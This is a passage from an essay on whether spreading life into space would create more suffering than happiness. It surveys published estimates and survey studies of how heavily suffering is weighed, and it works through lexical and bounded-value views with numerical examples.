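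Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, describes three ways people could spread animal life. They could terraform Mars until plants and animals could live there, send microbes to distant planets in the hope that some would take hold (which advocates call directed panspermia), or create virtual worlds with creatures in them. Predation, disease and early death would be common on any new world with a Darwinian ecosystem. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* argues that natural selection makes it predictable that suffering would prevail there, as it does on Earth.

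The suffering caused by sending microbes to other planets depends only loosely on how much territory an agent settles. One capsule could start a biosphere that lasts for billions of years on a planet its senders never visit, and they could hardly undo it. This is also the easiest source of suffering for an agent to prevent, because it only has to not send the capsule, and it gives up little since the senders are unlikely ever to see the results. Stopping every small group that likes the idea is harder. Tomasik suggests pausing to look for more compassionate alternatives.

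Biological animals may account for only a small part of the total suffering. Tomasik notes that terraforming would probably take thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred, after which nobody would need habitable planets. Simulated animals could then far outnumber living ones.

### Cruelty and retribution

Some agents would cause suffering on purpose. Anthis lists possible motives including revenge, justice, religion, sadism, and entertainment such as safaris and war games. New technology would let a few such people do far more harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds built for intense experience might produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds built for work. The human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that goes into conscious experience. So a sadist with a small share of a civilisation's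 computers might cause more suffering than all the industries that cause it through carelessness.

People who wanted to create happiness could do so just as efficiently, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect there to be many more of them. They guess that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. If both kinds of spending were equally efficient, cruelty would contribute about 1/40, or 0.025, to the suffering ratio. Laws might reduce this further. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of a society where 5% of people want to make some powerless group suffer and 95% object. In many kinds of society, fewer than 5% would then do it.

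Laws work only where someone can enforce them, so settlements beyond Kohler's limit would have to police themselves. If each had a 1% chance of falling under cruel rulers, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred settlements would. But the expected share under cruel rulers would still be 1%, so founding more settlements would not by itself raise s. It would rise only if remote settlements were more likely than near ones to fall under cruel rulers.

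### Published judgements of the balance

Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness, so it is not the probability that the future will be bad on balance. Someone could be certain that suffering will increase and also expect a thousand times as much happiness. Tomasik has elsewhere put the chance that suffering would exceed happiness, as a typical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly under 50%.

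An example from Althaus and Gloor shows how different the two questions are. They imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They count the event as an s-risk, but if each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, s is one in ten billion.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first extrapolate from the present by modeling a future in which today's mix of humans and animals spreads into space. Total welfare is positive if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Under the square-root rule, a brain with a million times as many neurons counts for only a thousand times as much, so the suffering of small wild animals such as insects outweighs human happiness.

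Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about intentions. They claim that the good futures will contain more net value than the bad ones contain net disvalue, but not that most futures will be good. Their reason is that agents who care about welfare would create happiness deliberately and efficiently, whereas selfish or indifferent agents would cause suffering mainly as a side effect. They conclude that colonisation has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

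According to a longtermist critique of their article, value may not be so easy to create. If a good life requires friendship, knowledge and contact with reality as well as happiness, a future that lacks any one of these may be worth little, while intense pain is terrible by itself. If agents devote 40 times as many resources to doing good as to doing harm, but a unit of this richer kind of value takes ten times the resources of a unit of suffering, the ratio of disvalue to value rises from 0.025 to 0.25. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that values only happiness, which may be as easy to produce as pain.

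Anthis sets out arguments on both sides, scores the strength of each and adds up the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30% and almost never highly positive. These are percentages of the calculations, which use different scores and methods, so they don't mean that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. A negative total also doesn't necessarily imply a ratio above 1, even though Anthis counts a unit of value and a unit of disvalue equally, because the scores also cover what would happen if humans didn't expand, which a disvalue penalty leaves out.

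The scoring involves a lot of judgement. Anthis treats factory farming and wild animal suffering as possible evidence for optimism, because people arguably don't intend either and so may not want bad things. Anthis also lists both as evidence for pessimism, because people could end them and choose not to.

Gottlieb compares the expected ratio of goods to bads, which is the inverse of s, with the rate at which a person would trade one for the other. He is hopeful about the ratio because much of today's suffering comes from people choosing the cheapest way to get something else. People who eat factory-farmed meat want the taste, not the suffering, and raising cows in a space colony would be so impractical that settlers would have a strong reason to perfect lab-grown meat. This is plausible for farm animals, but settlers could also use digital minds that suffer if those were the cheapest option.

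Gottlieb also considers six dangers that the political theorist Daniel Deudney associates with expansion into space: more violent wars, worse natural threats, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, totalitarian rule, divergence into alien species and unforeseen hazards. He usually replies that we have to compare these dangers with what would happen without expansion. For example, people could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth, but they could also use it to stop ones already on their way. Several of Deudney's dangers are mainly risks of extinction, and a quick extinction would raise the ratio more by ending happiness than by adding suffering. Gottlieb thinks we should colonise space, but he says he isn't especially confident.

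The evidence behind these judgements is very weak. Nobody has watched a civilisation spread between stars, and nobody knows whether a digital mind could suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that they are extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million years on Earth and much longer elsewhere. Anthis tells readers to take such estimates with "golf balls of salt". The authors are also not independent of one another, since Tomasik commented on drafts by Ćirković and by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and Brauner gave feedback on Anthis's essay. None of these writers gives a figure for s.

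### Building an estimate

An agent that needs a figure anyway can list the possible outcomes, give each one a probability, and estimate how much happiness and suffering it would contain. The table shows an example with invented numbers. The outcomes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

| Outcome (all numbers invented) | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Probability × happiness | Probability × suffering |
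|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly as planned | 90% | 1,000 | 5 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Heavy use of minds that suffer | 7% | 700 | 100 | 49 | 7 |
| Lasting conflict, with threats carried out | 2% | 300 | 400 | 6 | 8 |
| Near miss copied to every settlement | 1% | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 100% | | | 955 | 99.5 |

The suffering ratio is 99.5/955, or about 0.10. The near miss has a 1% chance of happening but accounts for 80% of the expected suffering. By far the most likely outcome has a ratio of 0.005, so an agent that planned only for that outcome would underestimate s by a factor of about 20.

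The result then depends on the probability of the near miss, which nobody can measure. If that probability were 0.1% instead, with the difference going to the planned outcome, s would be about 0.03. If it were 10%, s would be about 0.95. An agent that weighs suffering and happiness equally would have little reason for caution in the first case and would barely break even in the second.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. The table assumes that the near miss would create eight times as much suffering as the plan would have created happiness. This could happen if the plan devoted only part of its resources to happiness and the faulty machines used all of theirs in ways that caused suffering. If the near miss created only 1,000 units of suffering, it would account for about a third of the total, and s would again be about 0.03. A rare outcome dominates the ratio only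 if its probability multiplied by its suffering is large compared with the ordinary suffering in all the other cases.

Rare, extremely good outcomes affect the ratio less than rare, extremely bad ones. Moving a 1% probability from the planned outcome to a future with 8,000 units of happiness would reduce s only from 0.104 to 0.097, because expected happiness was already much larger than expected suffering. The optimistic view therefore depends on very good futures being much more likely than very bad ones, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe they are. If the future with 8,000 units of happiness were 40 times as likely as the near miss, s would fall to about 0.026.

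On the table's figures, the best precautions may be those against the near miss, even though they might seem wasted in 99 futures out of 100. Halving the probability of the near miss would remove about 40% of the expected suffering, while halving the suffering in all the other outcomes would remove only 10%.

A list like this can include only the outcomes somebody has thought of. Tomasik finds it plausible that most future suffering will come from something totally unexpected, perhaps a discovery in physics or neuroscience. An agent could add a row for unknown sources of suffering, but it would have little basis for filling in that row, and it would also need one for unknown sources of happiness.

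### Relieving suffering that already exists

Expansion might also relieve suffering that the agent didn't cause, such as that of wild animals on other planets. The philosopher David Pearce calls such efforts "cosmic rescue missions", and Tomasik sees several problems with them. Nobody has found life elsewhere, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for the missions. Even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and humanity was committed to helping them, Tomasik would still expect total suffering to rise, because those biospheres together would use far less energy than the computers a spacefaring civilisation could run.

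Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the opposite result with a calculation that they describe as "wild guesses". They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains many things we would care about on reflection. In that case, they assume, a quarter of altruistic resources would go to reducing the disvalue among them. They use the same 40 to 1 ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending, and assume that a given amount of resources can create or remove the same amount of disvalue. The expected reduction is

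0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5%

of what those resources could achieve, while the expected harm is 1/40, or 2.5%. Expansion would then prevent twice as much disvalue as it caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because the agents might run out of disvalue to relieve.

The result reverses if the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending is below 21 to 1, and the longtermist critique gives 10 to 1 as the highest ratio anyone could justify. At 10 to 1, expansion would cause harm worth 10% and prevent harm worth 4.5%. The critique's figure is lower partly because agents who spread through space will probably favour creating more life, so their idea of helping may include adding beings who suffer. The calculation also counts only deliberate harm. If careless uses of digital minds added harm worth another 2.4%, expansion's advantage would disappear even at 40 to 1.

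Buhler replies that causing suffering is far easier than reducing the suffering other civilisations cause. This is plausible for civilisations, because an agent can cause suffering with its own machines, but to stop another civilisation from causing it, the agent has to find that civilisation and then persuade, pay or defeat it. The reply is weaker for wild animals, which have no government to resist a rescue. It is also about how hard each task is, while the balance depends on how much effort agents put into each. A humane civilisation might work hard to relieve suffering and cause it only by accident.

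Relieving suffering doesn't lower the penalty, which counts the suffering caused without subtracting the suffering relieved. Suppose an agent's expansion would create 1,000 units of happiness, cause 100 units of suffering and relieve 150 that would otherwise have continued. Total suffering would fall by 50, and an agent that weighs happiness and suffering equally would value the expansion at 1,050 units. Its δ would still be 0.1, and it would still have a reason to look for ways to avoid causing the 100 units of suffering.

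## How heavily suffering is weighed against happiness

To get from the suffering ratio s to a penalty, an agent needs w, the moral weight of suffering, which is the number of units of happiness it requires to offset one unit of suffering of equal intensity and duration. The penalty is then

δ = w × s.

Buhler's ratio combines how much suffering the agent expects relative to happiness with how heavily the agent weighs it, because his x already includes any extra weight given to suffering. A group that reports a penalty of 0.2 might expect one unit of suffering for every 5 of happiness and weigh them equally, or it might expect one for every 500 and give suffering a hundred times as much weight. A critic who thought 0.2 was too high would probably dispute the forecast in the first case and the moral weighting in the second.

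Althaus uses much the same two quantities to think about priorities for the long-term future. A person's normative ratio corresponds to w, and the ratio of good to bad that the person expects corresponds to 1/s. The more the expected ratio exceeds the normative one, the better the future looks to that person. The two ratios are equal when δ is 1, the point at which careless expansion stops being worthwhile.

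Suppose four civilisations all expect one unit of suffering for every 50 of happiness, so that s is 0.02.

| Moral weight (w) | Penalty (δ) | Highest cost worth paying to halve the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1% of the project |
| 10 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | anything short of the whole project |
| 100 | 2 | none, since careful expansion only breaks even |

The four agree on every fact but disagree about whether to launch the ships. Careless expansion breaks even when suffering is given a weight of 1/s, which is 50 here. With the invented estimate of 0.10 from the table of outcomes above, that weight would be about 10.

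### When a pain and a pleasure are equally intense

To separate w from s, an agent needs a way to tell when a pain and a pleasure are equally intense. It could ask whoever feels them. If a person would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral, the two are equally intense for that person. An agent with a weight above 1 would then require more happiness to offset the pain than the person would.

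Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. He proposed telling traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trades they would make between the two. The EA Forum's entry on *Hedonium* credits him with that word, for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and with "dolorium" for the equivalent with pain. If he is right about efficiency, an agent that would accept a joule of dolorium only in exchange for at least 10 joules of hedonium weighs suffering 10 times as heavily as happiness. If dolorium produced five times as much feeling per joule as hedonium, the same trade would imply a weight of only 2.

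Knutsson objects that the comparison leaves out the work of designing and building the hardware, and that machines for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to make. That would be a reason to expect more suffering, so it would raise s but not change w.

An agent can easily count intensity twice. If the worst pain is ten times as intense as the best pleasure, an hour of it counts as ten units of suffering, so s already includes the factor of ten. An agent that also set w to 10 for the same reason would end up with a penalty ten times too large. The opposite mistake is to call a pain and a pleasure equally intense whenever the agent thinks the pleasure morally offsets the pain. Everyone's w would then be 1 by definition, and moral disagreements would show up in s, where they would look like disagreements about facts.

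Some people doubt that happiness and suffering lie on a symmetrical scale. Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering) addresses the objection that evolution has skewed our intuitions towards suffering. Vinding argues that people may be driven mainly by needs and cravings they want to relieve. If so, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus likewise held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On such views it makes little sense to call the best pleasure and the worst suffering equally intense, and better technology would not produce a pleasure to match the worst pain.

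### Equal weight

Classical utilitarians set w at 1, giving a unit of happiness as much weight as a unit of suffering, whoever has it. They also count the happiness of people who would not otherwise exist, a view the philosopher William MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also support the claim that it is good to create a flourishing one.

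Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, replies that many arguments for thinking it bad to create miserable lives don't also show that it is good to create happy ones. Someone who suffers has a problem, while someone who never exists isn't missing anything. He adds that even people who think happy lives are good might not think they can make up for miserable ones. A very large civilisation would probably contain trillions of beings in extreme suffering, even if they were a tiny minority, and Vinding asks whether any amount of good elsewhere could outweigh that.

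A commenter under the critique answers that impartial benevolence means trying to be a friend to everyone, including the many possible beings who would be glad to exist. Another objects that someone's gratitude for existing doesn't show that they are better off than if they had never existed, because then there would be nobody to feel deprived.

This dispute affects V, the denominator of δ. For an agent that is neutral about creating happy people, V is zero unless expansion also benefits people who would exist anyway. If V is zero, the ratio is undefined, however small the suffering. Raising w can't represent this view, because w sets how much happiness is needed to offset suffering, and here the new happiness doesn't count towards the total.

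### Extra weight

Many people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, but not infinitely more. Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it puts great importance on bringing about very good futures. The labels therefore depend on s as well as w. Someone with a weight of 1 is upside-focused if there is far more happiness to create than suffering to prevent, and downside-focused if the reverse is true.

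Gloor roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times, or maybe 1,000 times, as important as creating the best possible happiness. One of his examples, a flawed paradise where most lives are happy and 1% are spent in constant misery, suggests why the figure might be so high. If the misery is as intense as the happiness, s is 1/99, and δ reaches 1 only when the weight reaches 99. An agent with a weight of 10 would still welcome this future, but its penalty of about 0.1 would give it a reason to look for ways to help the 1%.

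A single weight may be too simple. Someone might trade headaches for good meals one for one and still want a thousand hours of happiness for each equally intense hour of torture. Such an agent has to multiply each kind of suffering by its own weight and then add up the results. If expansion causes 0.02 units of ordinary suffering per unit of happiness, at a weight of 1, and 0.0005 units of extreme suffering, at a weight of 1,000, then

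δ = 0.02 × 1 + 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.52.

Extreme suffering is about a fortieth of the total here but accounts for 96% of the penalty. If extreme suffering would occur mainly in rare disasters, an agent like this should worry about them even more than the estimates of s alone would suggest.

### No exchange rate

According to lexical views, no amount of happiness can offset the worst suffering. Strict negative utilitarians go further and give happiness no weight. δ has no finite value under either view.

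Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how to reach a lexical view from premises that look fairly harmless. His conclusion is that some lives are so full of torment that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. Two premises do most of the work:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
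- Enough lives that are not worth living will outweigh any number of good lives, even if the bad ones are only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.

The first step is to show that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten million billion. The first premise rules that out, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of a million. Now take any number of blissful lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it also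 outweighs the blissful ones.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its worst implication is that the extinction of all sentient life seems desirable, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. Giving up the assumption that we can always compare populations doesn't help much, because it still leaves the weaker conclusion that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of bliss. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If the fixed number is ten billion, each person's chance of a tortured life would have to be below one in 10¹⁸ to keep the expected number below ten billion.

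It helps more to reject one of the two main premises. We could reject the first and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, which many people find hard to believe, or reject the second and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Rejecting the second could also change how we judge the present world. If the short lives of most wild animals are only slightly bad, the best human lives might outweigh them however many there are.

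Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that a lexical view need not imply that extinction is better. Such a view compares tortured lives with good ones but doesn't cover other bad things, such as murder, which might be just as serious. Someone could also hold a lexical view and expect humanity to abolish suffering, or to prevent more of it than it causes. The point about murder is less useful as a case for expansion, because a civilisation that stays at home doesn't kill anyone by doing so, and the wrongness of killing gives it no reason to settle other stars. The hope of preventing suffering does give it a reason, but δ doesn't include it.

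Mogensen and Vinding also disagree about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong of using the child. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with no connection to the city except that rescuing her would destroy it, he no longer feels that the city's happiness must be given up. Vinding says the example is too mild, because suffering can be much worse than the child's and a lexical view could set its threshold at that more extreme level.

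A lexical agent that refuses to accept any chance of causing a tortured life will make the same decision even if safeguards remove 99.9% of the risk. It might avoid this by setting the threshold so high that it doubts anything will ever suffer that much, or by ignoring very small probabilities. Philosophers disagree about how lexical views should handle risk, and some think they can't do so without absurd results.

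### Asking people for their weight

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Three of the experiments, with Americans recruited online, bear directly on w. The researchers described a world containing happy and unhappy people, and asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. If the answer is p, p happy people make up for 100 − p unhappy ones. When the happiness and unhappiness are equally intense, the implied weight is p/(100 − p).

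In Study 1a, 474 people considered a world where happy people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and unhappy people as if they were being tortured. Some participants answered about the share of people, and others about the share of time in each person's life. Study 1b, with 356 people, introduced a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss) and varied whether each feeling was mild or extreme. Study 1c, with 278 people, used mild feelings and stated that they were exactly equally intense. Everyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of one feeling and an hour of the other, taken together, as neutral.

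| Study | Happiness and suffering described | Average share of happiness required | p/(100 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Falling in love and torture, share of people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| 1a | Falling in love and torture, share of time | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| 1b | Both extreme | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| 1b | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| 1b | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
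| 1b | Both mild | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| 1c | Equally intense and mild, share of people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| 1c | Equally intense and mild, share of time | 60.4% | 1.5 |

Torture may well be more intense than falling in love, so some of the 3.1 in Study 1a probably belongs in s. Study 1c largely deals with that problem, and its figures of 1.5 and 1.6 are the best evidence here that people give suffering extra moral weight. But those figures come from average answers, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, which amounts to equal weighting. The most common answer was 51%. The other participants must have averaged about 67%, for a weight of about 2.

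The mixed conditions in Study 1b are harder to interpret. If mild means 1 on the scale and extreme means 100, weighing happiness and suffering equally would require 99% of people to be mildly happy to offset 1% in extreme suffering. Participants asked for only 82%, which implies a weight of about 0.05, as if suffering mattered much less than happiness. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, equal weighting requires about 1% to be happy, but participants asked for 62%, which implies a weight of about 160. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so a real difference in values is unlikely to explain the gap. Participants probably didn't multiply numbers of people by intensity at all.

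Wording also made a large difference, which Althaus says in a comment under Vinding's critique surprised him more than anything else in the project. In one pilot study, a change that should have been irrelevant raised the median ratio from between 3 and 4 to 8.5. In another, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world where 10 people generally suffer, and the median answer was that it would need 1,000 happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1. The wording alone can change whether our four civilisations should expand. With s at 0.02, raising the weight from 1.6 to 100 raises the penalty from 0.03 to 2.

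### Other readings of the answers

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. According to David Reinstein's summary of their reports, one of them, Stijn Bruers, thinks the researchers were too quick to conclude that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. The researchers asked what would make a world positive overall, but not what would make it negative. Suppose someone regards any world with between 40% and 60% happy people as neither good nor bad overall. They would require 60% happy people for a good world and 60% unhappy people for a bad one. This view treats happiness and suffering symmetrically, but the first answer alone implies a weight of 1.5, almost exactly what Study 1c found.

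Bruers's suggestion would also explain a puzzling result in the paper. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one very happy or one very unhappy person to a world, the answers were symmetrical. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64 and adding an unhappy one scored 2.38, both about 1.6 points from neutral. The researchers suggest that people may judge a change to a world differently from the world as a whole. Asking the original question both ways round would help to show which explanation is right.

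The anonymous second evaluator doubts that the answers are meaningful moral intuitions. Nobody has experience choosing between populations, and in one of the later experiments fewer than half the participants could tell that two populations contained the same total happiness. This evaluator also objects to averaging different moral positions and reporting the result as what "people believe", since the average may not be anyone's view.

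The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws on another of the experiments, in which 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for fewer *unhappy* people grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center infers that most people would prioritise preventing a vast miserable population over creating a vast happy one, and that this priority might be stronger at the scale of space colonisation. It acknowledges that no comparison went beyond ten billion.

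A dislike of large populations may explain some of this pattern. The same participants also compared civilisations whose people were neither happy nor unhappy, and they became less keen on the larger one as the population sizes grew.

| Comparison | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

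Scores above 4 favour the larger population. If we measure from the neutral scores instead of from 4, the aversion to extra unhappy people shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.16 instead of growing. The preference for extra happy people shrinks proportionally more, from 0.47 to 0.23, so unhappiness still has a relatively larger effect in bigger populations. Points on a preference scale are not units of value, but this gives the Center's reading some support. If extra happiness adds less value as it accumulates but extra suffering doesn't count for less, δ will rise with the size of the territory even if s stays the same.

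### What a survey can settle

A survey can show what people think, how much they disagree and whether their answers change with the wording, but not whether they are right. For example, participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues tended to think that a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable would be better with another 1,000 people who suffered slightly less, because the average would improve. Few philosophers would accept that, and participants relied less on the average when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

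Even finding out what people think is difficult. Dean Spears reported that nearly three-quarters of participants in an earlier study saw a child's future happiness as a reason to create the child. Aaron argues in *Reply to Spears's "The Asymmetry of Population Ethics"* that confounding factors undermine the study and that people can misinterpret their own intuitions. Spears (2022) maintains in *Reply to Aaron* that how people respond is an empirical question.

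People's own choices might be better evidence than their survey answers. A commenter on Vinding's critique gives survey answers little credence because people also say they would take $1,000 over a 15% chance of $1 million. The commenter puts more trust in trade-offs that people make repeatedly and with experience, such as accepting some risk of injury to do an activity. Another commenter replies that a person who feels well may not be able to imagine agony, and that accepting a risk for oneself doesn't justify imposing it on someone else. A coloniser would impose almost all of the suffering on others.

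The surveys are more useful for a civilisation that has to decide collectively. The Center for Reducing Suffering claims only that a government representing its citizens' average views would put preventing the worst outcomes first. A government could act on those views without claiming that its citizens had weighed suffering against happiness correctly.

### When the agent is unsure of the weight

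An agent unsure of the right weight might average over the possibilities, but the result depends on whether it holds the value of happiness or the badness of suffering fixed. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the right weight is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 100. If it assumes that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, the average weight is 10.9, and if s is 0.02, the penalty is about 0.22. The agent could equally assume that suffering is just as bad on both views and that happiness is worth a hundredth as much on the second. A unit of happiness would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 on average, and the penalty would be 0.02/0.901, or about 0.022.

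The two methods use the same probabilities and weights, but their answers differ by a factor of ten, and the agent can't tell from either moral view which method to use. The difference is even greater if the agent gives a lexical view some probability. A 1% chance that the lexical view is right makes the penalty infinite if happiness is held fixed, but raises it by only about 1% if suffering is held fixed.

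## When value is bounded or the agent is averse to risk

Whatever weight an agent gives to suffering, the rule that it should expand when δ is below 1 assumes that twice as much value is twice as good and that each outcome counts in exact proportion to its probability. Many people reject one or the other of these assumptions, and an agent that does so may have reason to hold back from expanding even at a penalty of 0.1 or 0.01.

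### A ceiling on value

If value grows in proportion to resources, a tiny chance of a huge future can outweigh almost anything. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in one solar system. An agent that valued resources linearly would trade a guarantee of this utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and extinction otherwise. Someone who finds that trade fanatical might conclude that value has an upper bound, so that extra happy lives add less and less as total value approaches the bound.

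A bound on the value of the whole universe would change little in practice. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity could alter the total only slightly, and a smooth value function is almost linear over a small enough range. An agent with this view can therefore keep using δ as before. The bound affects its decisions only if it applies to the difference the agent itself makes and is low enough for the agent to approach.

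The effect then depends on how the agent combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Under separate aggregation, the agent adds up the goods and applies a bounded function to the total, does the same with the bads, and adds the two results. Under joint aggregation, the agent subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the function to the difference.

Forethought compares a future containing 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with one containing 5 units of goods and no bads. We can work through this example with the function v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1.

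| Future | Without a bound | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 9 | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The larger future has a penalty of only 0.1, but separate aggregation ranks it far below the smaller one. Going from 5 goods to 10 raises their value only from 0.83 to 0.91, while the single bad subtracts 0.50. Joint aggregation gives the same ranking as having no bound, as it always does when outcomes are certain, because a larger net total always has a larger value. A joint bound can therefore change only choices that involve risk.

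Separate aggregation makes an agent willing to give up much more for precautions. Without a bound, an agent facing the larger future would give up at most 1 of its 10 goods to remove the bad, which is the limit of δ found earlier for perfect precautions. With separate aggregation, the agent values 0.69 units of goods and no bads at 0.41, the same as the original plan, so it would give up as much as 93% of its goods.

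The size of the project also starts to matter. Suppose every unit of goods brings 0.1 units of bads, however far the agent expands. Without a bound, the agent never has a reason to stop. With separate aggregation and this function, the best size is 1/√δ, or about 3.2 units of goods, which gives a value of 0.52. At 100 units of goods the total value has fallen to 0.08, because the value of the goods was already near its ceiling while the disvalue of the bads was still growing.

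An agent might also cap the value of goods but not the disvalue of bads. The future with 10 goods and 1 bad is then worth 0.91 − 1 = −0.09, so the agent would rather stay home than bring it about.

### One part in 10²²

Forethought uses separate aggregation to get a much more extreme result. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, with extinction set at zero. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star has exactly half that value. If we define one unit of goods as the amount in that utopia, the function above fits, since v(1) = 0.5.

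Suppose a civilisation has spread to all 10²² stars in the affectable universe and uses one star's worth of resources for bads. The goods are worth v(10²² − 1), which is 1 − 10⁻²², and the bads are worth v(−1), which is −0.5. The total is 0.5 − 10⁻²², so the future just misses being mostly great because one part in 10²² of its resources went to bads.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The agent aggregates goods and bads separately, and the bound applies to the difference humanity makes.
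- Goods and bads go through the same function, and a star's worth of bads is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.
- The ceiling is so low that one such utopia gets at least halfway to it.
- The civilisation reaches all 10²² stars.

The low ceiling matters most. If it took 10²⁰ utopias to get halfway to the ceiling, about 1% of the stars would have to be used for bads before the future stopped being mostly great. Staying below that share would still be demanding, but a civilisation could hope to do it.

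A future can also miss the halfway mark without being worse than staying home. The future with one bad star is about half as good as the best one and much better than extinction. But the agent would very slightly prefer a single common-sense utopia with no bads, which is worth exactly 0.5. It would give up all but one of the other stars to get rid of one star's worth of suffering. The penalty in this case is 10⁻²², which an agent with no bound on value would ignore.

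### Problems with the bounded views

Forethought doesn't endorse any of these views, and its objections to joint aggregation are especially strong. Suppose goods and bads have equal weight, and a future contains a million galaxies of each. They cancel out, so the future is worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star, a tiny change among two million galaxies, raises the net total to 1 and the value from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for a mostly great future.

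A lower bound causes problems under either method. Suppose there are already 100 units of bads and no goods, so that the value is −0.990. Under separate aggregation, any further amount of bads lowers the value by less than 0.01, so the agent would accept it in exchange for 0.02 units of goods. Under joint aggregation, the agent would take a 50–50 gamble between vastly more bads and just enough goods to cancel the existing ones, because the gamble's expected value is about −0.5.

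Removing the lower bound avoids those results, but then a small chance of disaster can outweigh a large chance of a good outcome. Suppose expansion has a 90% chance of creating 100 units of goods and a 10% chance of creating 50 units of bads. The penalty is 5/90, or about 0.06. With joint aggregation, a ceiling on net value and no floor, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so the agent does not expand. Forethought points out that such a view may favour extinction, which is odd because it would otherwise be the most easygoing of the bounded views.

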